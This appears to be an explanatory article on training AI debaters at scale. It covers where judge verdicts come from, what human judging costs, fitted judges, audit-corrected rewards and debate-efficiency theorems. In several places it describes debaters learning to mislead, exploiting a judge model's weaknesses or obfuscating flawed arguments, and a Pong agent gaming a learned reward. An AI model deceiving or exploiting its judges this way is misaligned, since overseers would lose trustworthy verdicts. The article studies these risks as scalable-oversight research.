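# Supplying judge verdicts for training AI debaters at scale

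## Why debate training needs more verdicts than people can give

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue over an answer, a judge decides which one won, and the training process rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a person who could neither find nor recognise the answer to a hard question could still tell which of two strong opponents argued better. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

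Much of the experimental work since then has used finished models. The models argue, a judge picks a side, and the researchers count how often the judge picks correctly. The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, which requires a verdict for every debate held during training. Even a small run includes tens of thousands of debates.

### The debate game

In its simplest version the game has two debaters and five steps:

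1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. Nothing stops them from giving the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The debaters collect their rewards. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other side loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

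A debate of this kind follows a single line of argument. A full comparison of Alaska with Bali would cover the beaches, the weather in February and every reply to every point, but the judge sees only the parts that a debater thinks will win the exchange. This keeps debates short enough to judge. It also keeps debaters honest, but only if the 2018 paper is right that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In that case, a debater does best by telling the truth and defending it.

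The paper also gives a theoretical argument about which problems a weak judge might be able to settle. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle problems in the complexity class NP by checking a single proposed answer. If the same judge watches perfectly played debates, it can settle everything in PSPACE, which contains NP and includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and leave it to experiments to test whether human judges are good enough.

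Once trained, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer, so the original proposal requires verdicts only during training.

### Why every debate needs its own verdict

The debaters learn by self-play, in which one model, or copies of it, plays both sides. Programs that learned this way became extremely strong at Go and chess. Self-play suits debate because the opponent improves as fast as the learner, so the task never becomes too easy and the two sides stay evenly matched. If one debater were much stronger, it might get away with lies that its opponent could not refute.

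When a game of Go ends, the rules determine the winner, and a computer can apply them with almost no computation. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go and other board games, as a debate model with the rules of Go as the judge. A debate in ordinary language has no such rules, so a person or a model has to read it to decide who won.

Debaters are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The model generates a batch of debates, and the algorithm then makes statements that earned an above-average reward more likely and statements that earned a below-average reward less likely. Developers often find the average for a question by running several debates on it. Suppose a proposer, who gives an answer, debates a critic, who attacks it, eight times on the same question and wins three times. If a win earns 1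 and a loss earns 0, the proposer's average reward is 0.375, so its wins are 0.625 above average and its losses are 0.375 below. In each debate, the critic's difference from its own average is the same size with the opposite sign. If all eight verdicts went the same way, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question.

Each of these debates needs its own verdict, because the algorithm learns from the differences between verdicts. Earlier verdicts also soon stop being useful, because each update changes the debaters, which then produce transcripts that no judge has read.

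### Turning a verdict into a reward

The algorithm needs a number. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the reward to one debater, and let 1 − *r* be the reward to the other. The two always add up to one, and rescaling makes the game zero-sum in the strict sense: with *a* = 2*r* − 1, one side gets *a* and the other gets −*a*. Where a critic attacks a single proposed answer, *r* is the judge's view of whether that answer is correct. One of the judge prompts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) sets out exactly this rule: Alice wins if her original final answer is correct, and Bob wins if it is not. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, takes a model's assessment as the reward.)

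Developers can obtain *r* in at least four ways. The simplest is a binary win, with *r* equal to 1 or 0.

A judge can also state a confidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges divided their confidence between two answers in steps of five percentage points, from 5% to 95%, and could not choose 50%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a model judge marks each debater's answer correct or incorrect and attaches a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00, so it can mark both answers incorrect. In one recorded verdict it did so at 0.70. Neither debater is ahead in that case, so a zero-sum conversion would have to give each of them 0.5.

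Repeated votes on the same debate can also supply *r*. If five of eight judges vote for Alice, or if one model judge votes for her in five of eight attempts, *r* is 0.625. With human judges, eight votes on each debate cost eight times as much as one.

Finally, a model judge computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible verdict before choosing one. In the 2018 paper's small experiment, two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and the debater whose claimed digit had the higher logit won. That rule uses only the sign of the difference *d* between the two logits, but a developer can also use its size by computing *r* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

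The choice between rewarding a win-or-lose verdict and rewarding the judge's confidence matters most for a debater who is losing. Irving and colleagues observe that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, which worsens the expected final score but raises the chance of winning, and only the win counts. They expect debaters to do the same under a win-or-lose verdict. Suppose careful argument would leave the judge 40% confident in the losing side. A misleading claim would raise this to 90% if the opponent missed it and cut it to 10% if the opponent exposed it, and opponents miss such claims a quarter of the time. If the side the judge favours gets the whole reward, careful argument earns nothing and the misleading claim earns 0.25 on average, so training teaches the debater to mislead. If the reward is the judge's confidence, the misleading claim lowers the average reward from 0.40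 to 0.30.

A graded reward of this kind penalises only those risks that make the average worse. That seems right, because a losing debater may also take a risk by searching for a subtle argument that turns out to be sound. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a harsher rule, scoring each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's side. Under this rule, a certain 0.5 earns −1, while an even gamble between 0.9 and 0.1 earns about −1.74 on average, although the average probability is the same. The two debaters' scores also do not add up to a constant, so the game is not zero-sum.

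Binary votes can give the weaker side partial credit on average if they are noisy. A judge who votes for that side four times in ten gives it an expected reward of 0.4, even though each vote is all or nothing. A judge who always votes for the stronger side gives the weaker side no reward, even when the debate is close.

Grading does require more of people. Khan and colleagues at first showed their trainee judges a score designed to reward accurate confidence, and many concluded that they should always claim maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score and paid everyone their full rate to spend one to two hours on a training game for forecasters.

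### The count, the hours and the wages

For example, a modest training run on competition mathematics might use a 30-billion-parameter open model to play both sides. Each training step covers 64 questions with eight debates on each, so it needs 512 verdicts, one per debate. A run of 100 steps needs 51,200. At 2026 prices for rented training, the compute costs about $2.50 a step, or $250 for the run, which is roughly half a cent per debate.

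Human judges are slower and more expensive. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged debates between AI systems about COVID-19 claims in 448 sessions, which took about 11 minutes each. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments in "over a thousand hours" of annotator time, or a little more than nine minutes per judgment, although some of those sessions were consultancies, in which a single model argues with no opponent.

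Some studies report shorter times, but these are limits that researchers set. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 90 seconds with the material and then 30 seconds to choose an answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), researchers timed judges in a pilot and set a limit of five minutes per judgment.

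Judges' hourly pay varies less than the time they take. The study of COVID-19 claims paid about $16 an hour during participant selection, and Khan and colleagues paid $35. Two recent studies paid rates between these. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) paid $18 an hour, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) paid £16.93 and £19.63 an hour in its two debate conditions. Multiplying out gives the following for a single run.

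| Source of the judging time | Minutes per debate | Hours for 51,200 verdicts | Wages at $16 an hour | Wages at $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (limit) | 2 | 1,707 | $27,300 | $59,700 |
| *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (limit) | 5 | 4,267 | $68,300 | $149,300 |
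| Khan and colleagues (total hours divided by judgments) | 9.3 | 7,906 | $126,500 | $276,700 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (reported average) | 11 | 9,387 | $150,200 | $328,500 |

At 11 minutes per verdict and $16 an hour, judging a run costs about 600 times as much as the compute. One person working 40 hours a week without a holiday would need four and a half years to judge it. Researchers learn little from a single run, and even a modest comparison of four training set-ups, with three repeats of each, takes twelve. Those twelve runs need 614,400 verdicts and cost about $3,000 in compute and $1.8 million in wages.

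Existing studies give little reason to think that judges could save much time by hurrying. The two studies with the tight limits are the ones whose titles report that debate did not help. The limits may not be the reason, since Michael and colleagues, who did find a benefit, list other ways their study differed, including longer debates and judges who could ask questions. Still, among the human debates that their judges got wrong, 38% involved a judge who missed a clear argument from the honest side, and 25% involved a judge who ended the debate after one round. Reading speed also limits how fast judges can work. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* excluded participants who read faster than 400 words a minute. At that speed, a judge would need two and a half minutes just to read an average session in Michael and colleagues' study, which was about 1,000 words long.

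The wages also don't account for the time spent waiting for verdicts. The algorithm needs the verdicts from one step before it can produce the next step's debates, and judging 512 debates at 11 minutes each takes 94 hours. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21 after two weeks of training and selection. A panel of 21 would need about four and a half hours per step, or 56 eight-hour days for the whole run. A larger panel would be faster but would require more recruiting and vetting.

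Debate training also needs fresh judges. A judge who already knows the answer doesn't need the debate, so their verdict is weak evidence of how well the debaters argued. Khan and colleagues therefore never gave a human judge two questions about the same story, which left them with 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. Their model judges could see the same questions repeatedly. Training makes it harder to find enough fresh human judges. Eight debates on one question require eight different people, because anyone who has judged one already has a view on the answer. Judges in the study of COVID-19 claims completed an average of 8.8 debates each, and at that rate 51,200 debates would require about 5,800 people.

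### Letting a predictor judge most debates

Irving and colleagues expected this problem. Because "Human time is expensive", they propose training a model on a sample of human judgments to predict what a person would decide, and letting it judge most of the debates. They argue that this predictor can be less capable than the debaters, and can learn from less data, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They also suggest checking the predictor by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. The whole proposal assumes that judging is easier, and the 2018 paper does not test this with human verdicts.

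Verdicts for training can come from several sources. People can judge the debates themselves. A model judge can learn to predict human verdicts from a sample of them, or it can learn from questions with known answers. A general-purpose language model can also judge with only a prompt. Developers can combine these sources. Michael and colleagues suggest training an AI judge on known answers, on the probabilities that human judges give, or on both, and adding new human judgments as the debaters improve. For problems with an automatic check against the correct answer, including many in mathematics and programming, training can take its reward from that check instead of from a judge.

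## Judge models trained on a sample of human verdicts

The idea of using a predictor in place of human judges came from an earlier paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without showing them the score. People compared short video clips of the behaviour, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. Developers later used the same method to train chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

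### The 2017 method

Three processes run side by side:

1. The learner acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm pushes it towards behaviour with a high predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long. They pick the better one, declare a tie or say that they can't compare the two.
3. The predictor trains on all the choices collected so far, and the updated version supplies the rewards from then on.

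The predictor gives each moment of a clip a reward, and these add up to a score. If the two clips score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 beats 2) = e^(*s*₁) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is

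loss = −[*μ*₁ ln P(1 beats 2) + *μ*₂ ln P(2 beats 1)]

Here *μ*₁ is 1 if the person chose clip 1 and 0 if they chose clip 2, and *μ*₂ is 1 − *μ*₁. For a tie, both are 0.5.

In a debate, the predictor scores the two sides of one transcript instead of the two clips. Only the difference *d* between their scores matters, and the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), which also converts a model judge's logits into a reward. If *d* is 2 in Alice's favour, the predictor gives her a 0.88 chance of winning. A human verdict for Alice then adds 0.13 to the loss and a verdict for Bob adds 2.13, so the predictor's confident mistakes have the most effect on training.

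Some of those apparent mistakes are slips by the person. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. This assumption stops a few careless answers from distorting the predictor.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions. In the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The Atari runs used 5,500 comparisons and had more mixed results. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The paper estimates that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and about $36 for labelling at the US minimum wage.

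The 1% figure doesn't apply to debate because it depends on how long the learner played, and learning to play Atari takes a great deal of practice. The number of comparisons is a better guide, but a debate verdict takes 11 minutes, at least 130 times as long as a clip comparison. Collecting 5,500 verdicts would take about 1,000 hours and cost $16,000 at $16 an hour, compared with $250 of computing for the modest run priced earlier.

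### A debate run with a fitted judge

At least one published debate training run has used a judge fitted to human verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the studies by Michael et al. and Khan et al. Each example included a human judge's choice and stated confidence, though about one choice in ten may have been wrong.

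The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo because it gave overconfident probabilities when asked for them and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argue for the wrong answer in half of all cases. After fine-tuning, they used the probability the judge assigned to each debater's name instead of the confidence it wrote down. These probabilities no longer bunched at the extremes, and the judge's verdicts on held-out transcripts became more accurate.

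Training used direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. To create the pairs, one debater wrote two versions of each speech, so a two-turn debate branched into four transcripts. The judge scored all four, and each speech received the average score of the transcripts that contained it. Training ran for two rounds, each with 1,252 questions and two debates per question, and required about 20,000 verdicts. People would have needed almost 3,700 hours to give that many verdicts at 11 minutes each. The researchers trained the judge on existing human verdicts and collected no new ones for it.

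Arnesen and colleagues compared three rewards based on the judge's confidence with a fourth that recorded only which speech did better. All three produced stronger debaters than the fourth, and the plain probability worked slightly better than its logarithm or its log-odds.

The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, although its training included none of their transcripts. That is encouraging, but the researchers measured accuracy against known answers, so we can't tell from it how often a person would have given the same verdict on the new debates.

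This run also shows how practice has changed since the 2017 method. Christiano and colleagues had to train their predictor from scratch, whereas a modern judge starts as a language model that can already read an argument, and human verdicts only adjust it. The 2017 predictor was an average of several networks that kept learning during the run, while the 2024 judge was a single frozen model. RLAIF can even do without human verdicts.

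### Whether judging is easier than debating

Irving and colleagues assume that judging is easier than debating. The hope that a weaker predictor can learn from less data depends on this assumption.

The 2024 run gives some support to the claim about data. Its judge learned from 1,611 transcripts, while the debaters learned from 2,574 example speeches and then about 15,000 preference pairs. But the judge started as a much stronger model than the debaters, so it probably needed fewer examples.

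For the same reason, the run did not test whether a model weaker than the debaters can judge them. The debaters had more information than the judge because they could read the story, but they were not better at reasoning. After its initial training, the debater answered 66% of the questions correctly with access to the story, while the judge answered 77% correctly from only the debaters' speeches and quotations.

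The judge may also have had an easy task. It was just as accurate on debates with a single turn, in which neither side could reply, as on debates with two. When it read arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's, it was right 75% of the time, only two points less than with debate. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that it mostly weighed the evidence on each side and gained little from the rebuttals. The 2018 proposal depends on the judge following a long chain of objections and replies, which is harder. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that weaker models do worse than people at a similar task.

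A debate also lacks the fixed rules that make a finished game of Go easy to score. In a debate about a proof, judging whether an objection is sound may take as much skill as raising it. A model that predicts human verdicts must also reproduce people's mistakes, and skill at the subject doesn't help with that.

If a weaker model can't judge, developers have to use one about as capable as the debaters. They can probably afford to run it, since a judge mostly reads, and writes only a short verdict. But it is hard to supervise, because people can supply verdicts only on debates they can follow. On other debates, developers must trust the model to extend human standards correctly, which is close to the problem that debate was meant to solve.

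A judge model saves less on wages if it needs more human verdicts than expected. At $16 an hour, human verdicts on 1% of a 51,200-debate run cost about $1,500, and verdicts on 10% cost about $15,000. Developers can reuse the verdicts in later runs only while the debaters keep arguing in similar ways.

The worst outcome is a failure that nobody notices. A judge model that has fallen behind the debaters still returns a probability for every debate, and training then rewards whatever it gets wrong. It is therefore essential to compare the judge model with a person on the same debate, as the 2018 paper suggests.

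### Which debates people should judge

A developer who can collect only a few hundred human verdicts can pick debates at random or choose those from which the judge would learn most. Christiano and colleagues tried the targeted approach by training three predictors on different resamplings of the data. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent people the pairs on which the predictors' outputs differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than random selection.

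Selecting debates on which the judge model is uncertain can miss those where a debater has found a weakness in it, because the model declares that debater the winner with high confidence. An ensemble may miss these debates too, because predictors trained on the same verdicts can have the same weakness.

Suppose a judge has given verdicts on 1,000 debates. It was unsure about 100 and got 50 of them wrong, and it was confident about the other 900 and got 45 wrong, so its overall error rate is 9.5%. A developer who audits 50 of the uncertain debates finds about 25 errors, which are useful for training. But this sample includes none of the confident errors, and its error rate of about 50% is far higher than the judge's overall rate. A random sample of 50 debates would contain only about five errors, but it would give an unbiased estimate of the overall rate.

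Splitting the audits gets some of both benefits. If the developer audits 25 debates from each group, it expects to find 12.5 errors among the uncertain debates and 1.25 among the confident ones. Each audited debate represents four debates in the uncertain group or 36 in the confident group, so the estimated total is 50 + 45 = 95 errors, which is correct. This works only if every debate has a known chance of selection above zero, because no weighting can correct for a rule that always skips confident verdicts.

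### When to retrain the judge

Christiano and colleagues also tested having people label behaviour only at the start of training, and the results were poor. In the video game Pong, some learners worked out how to avoid losing points but not how to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The predictor had captured part of the goal from early play, but the learner then moved into situations that the early labels did not cover. The researchers conclude that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

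A debate judge fitted once to old transcripts faces the same risk. Chatbot developers have usually responded by collecting new comparisons and retraining in rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes "iterated online" training. About once a week, the team collected human comparisons on its latest models, retrained the predictor on old and new data together, and trained a new chatbot against it. In a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the chatbot whose data included these later rounds. Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023), in *Llama 2*, also gathered comparisons in weekly batches, because the predictor became less accurate as the chatbot changed.

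Later work sometimes uses "online" in a weaker sense. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) generate new responses in each round but label them with a fixed model trained on existing preference data. Similarly, the debaters in the 2024 debate run produced new transcripts for the second round, and an unchanged judge scored them. Generating new debates gives the judge no information about how people would judge them.

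Retraining a debate judge during a run seems practical. Five updates with about 100 new verdicts each would use about as many verdicts as a 1% audit, which takes 512. A panel of 21 people would judge each batch in a little under an hour. In the 2017 experiments, the rate of label requests halved each time the elapsed training time doubled. Over 100 training steps, this schedule would put about 99 of the 512 verdicts in the first step, ten in the tenth and one in the last. That suits a predictor that starts with no knowledge, but a language model already judges tolerably at the start, so a developer who expects trouble later in training has good reason to save more verdicts for then.

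Each update to the judge also changes the reward, so a debate that received 0.8 last week might receive 0.4 today. The same version of the judge should therefore score all the debates that the algorithm compares with one another. New verdicts should be added to the old ones, as they were in 2017, because a judge trained only on recent debates might become worse at assessing earlier tactics that the debaters could return to.

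### One person or several

A developer who can collect 900 human verdicts can have one person judge each of 900 debates or three people judge each of 300. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for human bias. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. The gain disappears if all three share the same prejudice, and shared beliefs are the concern Irving and colleagues raise in that passage of their 2018 paper.

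For training a predictor, it is usually better to collect one verdict on each of many debates than several verdicts on each of fewer debates. Cross-entropy loss works with noisy labels. If 70% of people would side with Alice in debates of a certain kind, a prediction of 0.7 has the lowest average loss, and the predictor can learn this from single verdicts on many such debates. Using more debates also covers more arguments.

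Repeated human verdicts matter more when the developer is checking the judge model. If the model picks Alice and one person picks Bob, the model may be wrong, or people may be split. The developer can tell which by collecting several human verdicts on the same debate.

### Correcting rewards with audits

Human verdicts can also enter the reward directly. Let *m* be the model judge's verdict on a debate and *h* the verdict that a person would give. The developer audits each debate with probability *p*. Let *A* be 1 if an audit takes place and 0 otherwise. The audit-corrected reward is

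*r* = *m* + (*A*/*p*)(*h* − *m*)

Most debates receive the reward *m*. An audited debate also receives the correction *h* − *m*, multiplied by 1/*p* to account for similar debates that nobody audited. Since *A* equals 1 with probability *p*, the average of *A*/*p* is 1, and the average reward is *m* + (*h* − *m*) = *h*. The model judge's errors therefore cancel out on average, however inaccurate the judge is.

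The cost is noise. For a given debate, only *A* is random. Its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so *A*/*p* has variance (1 − *p*)/*p*, and the variance of the reward is

(*h* − *m*)² (1 − *p*)/*p*

Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors Are Not Always Observed*, developed corrections of this form for data with missing entries. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied them to learning from rewards. "Doubly robust" means that the average comes out right if either the model's predictions or the sampling probabilities are correct. In an audit, the developer sets the probabilities, so the second condition is easy to satisfy. A better model judge reduces the noise because it usually makes *h* − *m* small.

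If the model judge passes a debate (*m* = 1) that a person would fail (*h* = 0), and 1% of debates are audited, the debater receives 1 with 99% probability and 1 − 100 = −99 with 1% probability. The average reward is 0, as it should be, but the variance is 99. An ordinary win-or-lose reward has a variance of at most 0.25, so the developer would have to average about 400 such debates to reduce the variance to that level.

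| Audit probability | Human verdicts in a run of 51,200 debates | Wages at 11 minutes and $16 an hour | Reward when an audit overturns a pass | Variance under full disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 512 | $1,500 | −99 | 99 |
| 5% | 2,560 | $7,500 | −19 | 19 |
| 10% | 5,120 | $15,000 | −9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25,600 | $75,100 | −1 | 1 |

In a real run, people would agree with the judge model on most debates. If they disagree with one verdict in ten, the average variance at a 1% audit rate is 9.9, still about 40 times that of an ordinary verdict.

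The effect on training is worse than these averages suggest. Suppose the debater uses the same trick in eight debates on one question, and the model judge passes all eight. There is a 92% chance that no one audits any of them, in which case the rewards are identical and the debater learns nothing. If a person audits one and fails it, the rewards are seven 1s and one −99, which average −11.5. The audited debate falls 87.5 below average, so training strongly discourages its exact wording. The other seven are 12.5 above average, so training encourages them even though they contain the same trick. These effects balance out over a very large number of debates, but a run of 100 steps may end long before that.

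Developers often limit extreme rewards or divide rewards by their spread. Doing so here would keep one audit from dominating an update, but the average reward would no longer be guaranteed to equal *h*.

Rare human verdicts probably do more good as training data for the judge than as corrections to the reward. A judge that learns from one overturned verdict can lower its score for every debate that uses the same trick, including debates that nobody audited. The judge isn't guaranteed to generalize correctly from that verdict. The audit-corrected reward does have a guarantee, but it applies only to an average over far more debates than a low-budget run contains.

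### How many human judgments one debate needs

Another way to save human time is to use less of it in each debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a judge can check reasoning of any length with a fixed number of human judgments. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater also does not need to do much more work than it would take to solve the problem directly.

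In the simplest protocol, the proposer writes out every step of the reasoning. The critic challenges one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the proposer made a mistake anywhere, an honest critic can point to it and win. In the paper's example, a language model drafts a legal contract, and a person reads a few sentences selected through the two models' debate. The protocol assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole argument step by step.

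People do not always agree about a step, so the paper has a version for noisy judgments. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning, and the proposer leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw. The proposer must state how likely a human rater is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If the critic objects, several raters judge whether the flaw exists, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

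The number of raters still doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be huge. It grows with the square of *K*, which measures how far small changes in human answers can shift the final result. The published protocol requires 192*d*² log 100 judgments, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1 and a natural logarithm, this is about 20 million. The researchers chose constants that make the proof work and did not try to make them small, but even an ordinary survey would need about 290 raters to estimate a 75% share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The theorem also guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Raising this to 95% by majority vote would take roughly 65 repetitions.

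In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of information that a judge has to inspect in a setting without noise. If a circuit of *s* logic gates does the calculation, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 for a million gates. About 20 of those 23 bits identify the gate that the critic disputes, and the other three are its output and two inputs. The paper also proves that for any question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the question. These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the error.

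Real critics may not be able to find the flaw in an argument. A dishonest proposer can split a problem into parts so that one of the answers is wrong but neither debater can work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses it by replacing the critic with an estimator, which gives a probability for each part and does not have to find the flaw. The debate then continues on one disputed part at a time until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, which means that no efficient procedure can tell two cases apart. If the prover can't tell the flawed part from the sound ones either, it can't exploit the estimator's ignorance. The main guarantee concerns how much computation an honest debater needs, assuming that small errors in the estimates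 don't change the answer.

A second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful. It shows that a single model can prove its answer to a judge if the answer would still hold with a small share of the human judgments wrong. The judge can then rely on spot checks. If more than 5% of the judgments behind an answer are false, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The full proof is more complicated, because the model must also show that it asked the right questions. Spot checks aren't enough when an answer depends on every judgment being right, so the judge has to check them all.

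All of these bounds apply to one debate or one proof. Training multiplies them by the number of debates, which depends on how quickly the models learn and isn't limited by any of the theorems. Even if each debate needed exactly one human judgment, the example run would still need 51,200 judgments, but each could take less time. If a person could check a single step in one minute instead of reading a whole debate for 11, this would cut the judging time from about 9,400 hours to 850 and the wages from $150,200 to $13,700.

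In the noisy protocol, a debate needs no human judgment if the critic accepts every step. But the critic loses such a debate whenever the proposer's conclusion stands, so objecting can't leave it worse off. A critic trained to win would probably learn to object every time.

Developers could send these small questions to a fitted judge and keep people for audits, but the proofs don't cover that arrangement. They allow for human answers that vary at random, whereas a fitted judge tends to repeat the same error on the same kind of question, and debaters can learn to exploit those errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that predictors trained on limited samples of human judgment are likely to be flawed, and leave open whether debate can still work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions. In a conference presentation of the same work, they add that debaters may also exploit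 questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

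## Judge models trained on known answers or used without further training

Training a judge on human verdicts requires people to read debates, and the judge learns their mistakes along with their good judgment. Developers can avoid both problems by training the judge on questions whose answers they already know. They can also prompt an existing language model to judge, without further training. Neither method takes human time for each debate, but a judge trained on known answers has to generalise to questions that nobody can answer yet, and a prompted judge has to be accurate enough from the start.

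### Training on known answers

Training works much as it does with human verdicts, except that the loss compares the judge's probability with the answer key instead of a person's choice.

The main advantage of training on known answers is that the answer key labels every new debate on the same question. The judge in the 2024 debate run by Arnesen and colleagues learned from 1,611 human verdicts. Collecting that many again would take about 295 hours at 11 minutes each and cost about $4,700 at $16 an hour. With an answer key, a developer can generate a thousand debates with the current debaters, label them immediately, and retrain the judge as the arguments change.

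A developer who knows the answers to the training questions can reward the debaters for being right, without using a judge. A judge trained on known answers is therefore useful only if it also works on questions whose answers the developer doesn't know.

Irving and colleagues used a judge of this kind in their experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier to name a digit from six random pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time, and then froze it. Two debaters then took turns choosing the six pixels. One argued for the true digit, and the other argued for a false digit it had to commit to in advance. The judge chose the true digit on 88.9% of the images, even when the second debater could pick the most promising of the nine wrong digits.

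Although the classifier had never seen pixels chosen by a debater, its training carried over to the debates, but unevenly. Its mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, while the successful lies in the debates clustered on 8 and 9, and a 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8. The researchers attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have a stroke.

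### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Anthropic trained a language-model judge on known answers in 2023. The debaters and the judge started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, the company's leading model at the time. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions about long passages, with each question reduced to two options. The researchers used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for validation.

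Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the passage. Each debater wrote a single argument for its assigned option without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had struggled to engage with each other over several rounds. A program marked the quotations that matched the passage, and the judge was instructed to trust only those.

After each debate, the debater arguing for option A received a reward equal to the judge's logit for A minus its logit for B, and the debater arguing for B received the negative of that number. On some of the questions, the judge also took a training step towards the correct option.

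On the validation questions, the judge chose correctly 73.1% of the time before training, 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge, trained on the same answers but shown only the question and the options, scored 67.2%, 66.0% and 67.0% at the same points. This controls for the possibility that the main judge improved just by learning how correct options tend to be worded, since the blind judge could have learned the same thing but did not improve on new questions. The benefit of reading the arguments grew from 5.9 points before training to 10.7 after 50 steps.

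Each of these accuracies is an average over debaters of different strengths, so the rise reflects a better judge rather than better debaters. The rise is modest, and with 500 questions, sampling error alone is about two points on each accuracy. The comparison between judges is somewhat more precise than those separate errors imply, because the judges were tested on the same questions.

The researchers had hoped the judge would also become more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, but they saw no strong effect. Accuracy fell considerably when one debater was much stronger than the other, though the judge from step 50 did better in these debates than the untrained one.

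Arnesen and colleagues found that their frozen judge's accuracy rose by about four points as the debaters improved. Accuracy did not improve when they trained consultants the same way.

The transcripts suggest a reason for the difference. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultant figure was noisy. In a trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first. A debater who makes unsupported claims looks weak beside an opponent with evidence, but a consultant has no opponent and can do just as well by repeating itself.

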